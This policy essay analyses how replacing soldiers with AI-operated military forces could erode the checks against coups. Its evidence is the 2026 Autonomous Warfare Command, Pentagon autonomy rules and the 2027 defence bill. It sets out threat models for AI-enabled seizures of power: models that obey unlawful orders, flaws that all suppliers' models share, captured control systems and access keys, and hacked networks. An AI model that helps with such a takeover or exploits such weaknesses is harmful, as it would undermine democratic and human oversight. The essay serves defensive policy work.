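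A human soldier's duty to refuse a patently illegal order comes from military law, so neither the president nor a contractor can cancel it. No American statute gives an AI system an equivalent duty. If Congress enacted such a statute along the lines O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a supplier that trained a military model to refuse a coup would be obeying the law, and the complaint about a private veto would be much weaker.

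## Divided control, funding and distance when AI replaces the soldiers

Divided control, funding and distance depend less directly on soldiers' beliefs than norms do, but each has still depended on people, so they may not hold when AI replaces the soldiers. Divided control relied on officers who judged whether orders were lawful, funding on soldiers who wanted their pay, and distance on a general's need to gather thousands of troops. A law specifying which orders military AI must refuse would protect the republic only if Congress passed it before an AI-operated force could seize power. The Pentagon plans to have a single headquarters for its drones and robots working by October 2027.

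### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer is to lead it as a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in operations. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities". The army, navy and other services normally recruit and equip forces, and combatant commanders use them. The new command would do some of both, because Hegseth wants it to have its own personnel, budget and power to buy weapons.

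A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders, Owen West, a former energy trader at Goldman Sachs, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, report directly to Hegseth. In an open letter in October, they promised to move buying decisions and money down to frontline units, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In a memo of 30 November, reported by Vincent in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they set deadlines of 31 December for discussing the command's legal powers with Congress and 7 January for sending President Trump a nominee for commander. If Congress passes no legislation, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

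The army moved even faster. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems and a post for an executive to buy them. He also told at least six army branches, including aviation and armour, to plan units around these systems (Demarest, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, 2026). Within two weeks the army was calling its organisation the Futures and Autonomy Command (Myers, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*, 2026). Every service will set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

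Hegseth argues that the war in Ukraine shows the need to adapt quickly, and that no single type of drone wins wars. He wants the people who use drones to work directly with the engineers who build them, without waiting for Pentagon purchasing offices. The military case for this is serious, because a drone that worked last spring may be useless once the enemy learns to jam it.

Critics think speed will weaken oversight. Turse (2026), in the Intercept article *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, argues that the command's buying powers are meant to thwart effective oversight, and quotes an anonymous former Pentagon official who expects "a fiasco financially". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command's purpose is to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on the battlefield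 whenever feasible. Months earlier, Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, warned that the Pentagon was already spending tens of billions of dollars on such technology without adequate safeguards.

The prediction of waste is hard to judge because the command does not yet exist and the Pentagon has released few details. Having its own budget does not in itself make a command dangerous, as Special Operations Command has had one since the 1980s. But its troops are people who can refuse an order, while the new command is meant to rely increasingly on machines.

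### Current rules and the 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not forbid weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined an appropriate level of judgment. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there is no agreement even on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

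In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence authorisation bill for 2027 that would put the review into law and add detail to it. People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene, and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision that would keep people in authority over lethal force.

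The bill also promotes the technology. It would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with limited buying powers, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Hegseth announced a similar command three months later. Committee members chose a command over a new military service after a "very long, very spirited" debate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

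None of this was law at the start of December. The House had passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing it with the Senate committee's text. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits in the final bill.

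The Senate committee's rules would help most against machines that malfunction or pursue their own aims. They would help much less against a lawless president, because he would command the people able to intervene. The rules would require the machines to comply with international law, rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict, treaties and Pentagon policy. That list, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, leaves out the Constitution and domestic laws such as the Posse Comitatus Act. Those laws would still apply to the people giving the orders, but nobody would have to design the machines to follow them. The Pentagon has also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the machines.

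### Who would judge whether an order is lawful?

The Constitution's division of control would apply to an AI-operated force without amendment. Congress would still fund it and write its rules, the Senate would still confirm its commanders, and courts could still rule against the president. In 1868 this division worked partly because General William Emory knew the statute on army orders and told Andrew Johnson that officers had to follow it. If machines carry out the orders, somebody else has to judge whether they are lawful.

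The remaining commanders could make it, but there would be few of them, and the president could dismiss any who objected. They might also have very little time. Critics told a hearing in September that AI may choose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026). One Pentagon project is developing AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to finding and attacking targets (Breaking Defense, 2026). With an AI staff and AI troops, a commander might be the only person who saw the whole plan.

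Whoever writes a model's rules would decide in advance which orders it refuses. At present that could be a company or an office in the Pentagon. Congress has a better claim, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the government and regulation of the armed forces, and a military model's rules seem to fit that description. One advantage of writing the rules years before a crisis is that the writers don't know whom the rules will help. But they cannot foresee every crisis, and a soldier can notice something the rules leave out.

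The most power might lie with whoever controls the access keys, the secret codes that prove an order comes from an authorised person. Such keys should make it harder for a general to stage a coup. When Abraham Lincoln dismissed George McClellan in 1862, the outcome depended partly on soldiers devoted to McClellan. A president could cancel a modern general's codes in seconds, and machines that checked the codes would then stop obeying him, regardless of how anyone felt.

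The same arrangement would make a president harder to stop. If the Senate convicted him, he would immediately lose legal command, but the machines would keep accepting his codes until somebody cancelled them. A court ruling would not affect the machines until an official entered it into the system. If only a few technicians could make these changes, and they all worked for the president, divided control would depend on them in a crisis.

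Congress could try to build the division of power into the machines. In 1867 it required all of the president's military orders to pass through one general. A modern law could require machines to reject any order to operate inside the United States unless a second official, whom the president cannot dismiss, had approved it. Unlike a clause of the Constitution, this safeguard could physically block an order.

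Courts might strike down a law like this as an intrusion on the president's command. It would be most likely to survive if it covered only domestic operations, because much of the president's power to use troops at home comes from statutes that Congress can amend. The law could also delay the response to a real attack, so it would need an exception for attacks, which a dishonest president would try to use. Whoever maintained the lock could also remove it.

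The states might also lose some of their control. If the National Guard's machines needed codes or software from Washington, a president could disable them without first taking lawful command of the Guard, and before the governor had time to go to court.

### What Congress could stop by withholding money

An AI-operated force would have needs of its own, but it would avoid many of the costs that make soldiers depend on Congress. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) sets aside about $116.5 billion for the pay, allowances and retirement contributions of active members of the army, navy and marines alone.

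| What the force needs | What happens if Congress stops the money |
|---|---|
| Wages, pensions and recruits | Little, because only a small human staff needs them |
| New chips and machines | The force stops growing |
| Electricity and fuel | Computing centres stop if the power is cut off, but suppliers may give credit |
| Spare parts and ammunition | The force shrinks over months or years |
| Software updates | The force keeps working but becomes easier to hack or outwit |

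Congress still has real power over the growth of autonomous forces. The Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, more than $53 billion of it through reconciliation, according to Defense One (2026). Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, and here it would bypass the committees that normally decide defence spending. In May, Inside Government Contracts (2026) called the dependence on reconciliation a significant risk. In June, House appropriators backed the $1 billion in the ordinary budget. In October, the Autonomous Warfare Command's start-up money also depended on a reconciliation bill that might not pass, as Myers reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026).

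How Congress provides the money matters as much as the amount. Of the Pentagon's request, $39.2 billion was for a "multi-year investment" that included factories, according to DefenseScoop. Senate appropriators wanted more money for drones but preferred to vote on it every year. They argued in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash" would not be enough. Their aim was steady production, but a yearly vote also forces the regular public debate that Alexander Hamilton relied on. The two-year limit, as attorneys general read it, would not force that debate for weapons. As machines replace soldiers, more of the military's cost would fall outside the limit.

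Stopping a force that already exists is much harder. In 1877 the army worked for four and a half months without pay because the soldiers could expect their money later, and machines would work without any prospect of pay. A coup usually takes days, but if an AI-operated force without spare parts lost 5 per cent of its machines each month (an invented figure), it would still have 79 per cent of them after four and a half months and 54 per cent after a year.

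The companies that supply parts and run the computing centres still need money, so a loss of funding would affect them instead of soldiers. They could stop work or extend credit. The law that let the army contract for food and clothing in 1877 without an appropriation still exists, and it covers fuel, but not chips or spare parts.

A private backer might also be able to afford a small machine force. If an armed robot cost $100,000, an invented price, the $130 million that Timothy Mellon gave towards military pay in 2025 would buy 1,300 of them. A president with rich friends could then maintain a small force without Congress, as James II maintained his army without Parliament.

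Congress would be safer with machines in one respect. The unpaid soldiers who besieged it in 1783 would not go home until somebody paid them what they were owed. Machines are owed no back pay, so Congress could order them destroyed without first finding the money, though it would still need somebody to carry out the order.

Congress could also limit the number of armed machines. Every year it sets the number of people who may serve on active duty, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) does this for 2027 under the heading "End strengths for active forces". After the Civil War, such limits kept the army small for decades. Congress decides how many drones to buy, but it sets no similar limit on how many armed machines the military may operate. A president could therefore command a growing force while obeying every limit on troops.

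### Do distance and many cities still help?

The early army's scattered garrisons would have been slow to gather for a march on Washington, but every base in a networked force can receive an order at the same moment. The machines still have to travel, and a small drone cannot cross a state on one battery, but nobody would have to gather them if bases near many cities already had their own. Section 322 of the Senate bill concerns using unmanned systems to protect military installations, which is sensible but would put more of these systems inside the country.

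The lack of a dominant city would also protect the country less if machines replaced soldiers. A plotter who needed 500 soldiers to hold each of the 50 state capitals would have to recruit 25,000 people in secret. If he used machines instead, he would need 25,000 of them but far fewer accomplices. Having many cities would then protect the country only if the force were too small to hold them all.

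Other parts of this protection would last longer. A usurper would still need tax collectors, judges and mayors to cooperate, at least until AI could do their jobs too. The fifty state governors could still tell the public that his orders were unlawful.

Better communications would also remove one of the dangers of the early republic, when the government in Washington was too far away to supervise generals such as James Wilkinson and Andrew Jackson. A government that can see what every machine is doing, and recall it, has much less to fear from a distant commander. The danger would shift to the people at the centre who control the network.

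Networks also make oceans less useful as a defense, because a foreign government could break into the software of machines already in America without sending an army across the Atlantic. But networks can fail. In an article republished by Common Dreams, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center warns that an enemy will look for ways to disrupt a "robot army". Loyal Americans could try this during a coup. Whether it would work depends on what the machines do when they lose contact, because a machine that carries on with its last order would be harder to stop than one that shuts down.

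### Rivalry in AI and Hamilton's fear

Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 8* that constant danger would bring large armies and a stronger executive. Competition in military AI could have this effect even with no rival troops near the border. According to a Pentagon memo Turse quotes, the country must "dominate" in new fields, including AI and robotics. Telle wants an army that "never enters a fair fight". If a rival might gain a decisive lead in a few months, every delay for testing or debate looks dangerous.

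The Cold War is a reason not to expect the worst, because civilian government survived a decade in which military spending took nearly three times the 3.22 per cent of national output that Senate appropriators have proposed for 2027. Under Michael Desch's theory, a foreign rival should also make generals easier to control. But the Cold War armies were made up of people, and a rivalry that rewards speed gives governments a reason to remove people from decisions. That could weaken the other restraints even if the rivalry never made a general want to seize power.

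Secrecy makes the problem worse. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen when the general knows more about the outside threat than the ruler does. Congress may be at a similar disadvantage with AI, because defence officials and companies know far more than its members about what American and foreign systems can do. If Congress wrongly believed that China was far ahead in military AI, as Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was in missiles in the late 1950s, it could pay for a force that it would struggle to control.

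### Several suppliers and several commanders

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. This is a form of counterbalancing that uses machines running on different models instead of rival armies. The two recommendations are more interdependent than they may seem.

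Suppose each supplier's model has a 5 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order. The last column of the table assumes a 4 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes all the models obey together, and treats the rest of each model's risk as independent. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that the coup gets the machines it needs | One supplier | Three suppliers, independent flaws | Three suppliers, mostly shared flaws |
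|---|---|---|---|
| The plotter needs all the machines | 5% | 0.01% | 4% |
| The plotter needs only one supplier's machines | 5% | 14% | 7% |

Buying machines from several companies helps prevent a coup only if no one company's machines are strong enough to carry it out, or if the other companies' machines would actively resist it. If the plotter needs every machine, three independent suppliers make the coup almost impossible. But if one supplier's machines are enough, adding suppliers gives him more chances to find a model that obeys.

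Shared flaws are likely, and they remove most of the benefit of using different companies' models. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output, so a trick that works on one may work on the rest. The Pentagon could also reduce the variety of models by excluding companies that refuse its terms, as it has tried to do with Anthropic. It would have to test the models together for shared weaknesses rather than assume that models from different companies behave differently.

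The models could also share a weakness in the systems that pass orders to them. In 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, covering all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Department of Defense memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* requires the services to follow this manager's direction on buying and funding, and gives the manager power to enforce joint technical standards. Common standards let the services fight together and make it easier to replace one supplier with another, but they may also let whoever captures one control system direct machines from every supplier.

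The manager reports to the deputy secretary, who can also waive the review of autonomous weapons. This reporting line and the Autonomous Warfare Command both move the Pentagon towards central control, although it wants frontline units to make more of the buying decisions.

Some military experts oppose a central command for robots for reasons unconnected with coups. In the Common Dreams article, Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute says robots should go to the lowest levels of each service, since many will become part of a soldier's own equipment. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which takes money from weapons companies, argues that a central command would make the machines less responsive to the commanders who need them. If they are right, spreading control would make the force both safer and more effective. The argument for central command is that scattered units would buy incompatible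 drones, wasting money and failing to work together in a large war.

Limiting what one person can direct is the more important of the two proposals, but it is hard to apply. A very small number of machines might be enough for a coup, because larger forces may stand aside, as they did in Ghana in 1967. Congress could probably divide control among generals, but to prevent a self-coup, the limit would also have to cover the president, whom the Constitution makes commander of the whole force.

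Separate forces also need a reason to oppose one another. The second armies that James Quinlivan studied deterred coups by being near the capital and certain to fight, and a machine force could do both better than any human guard. If it answered only to the president, it would protect him from his generals but leave Congress unprotected from him. A safer arrangement might keep human troops, or machines under a different authority, close to the capital, but Erica De Bruin found that creating a rival force can itself provoke a coup attempt. The services already compete with the new command for money and people, so Congress would do better to settle who controls which machines before the command has many of them.
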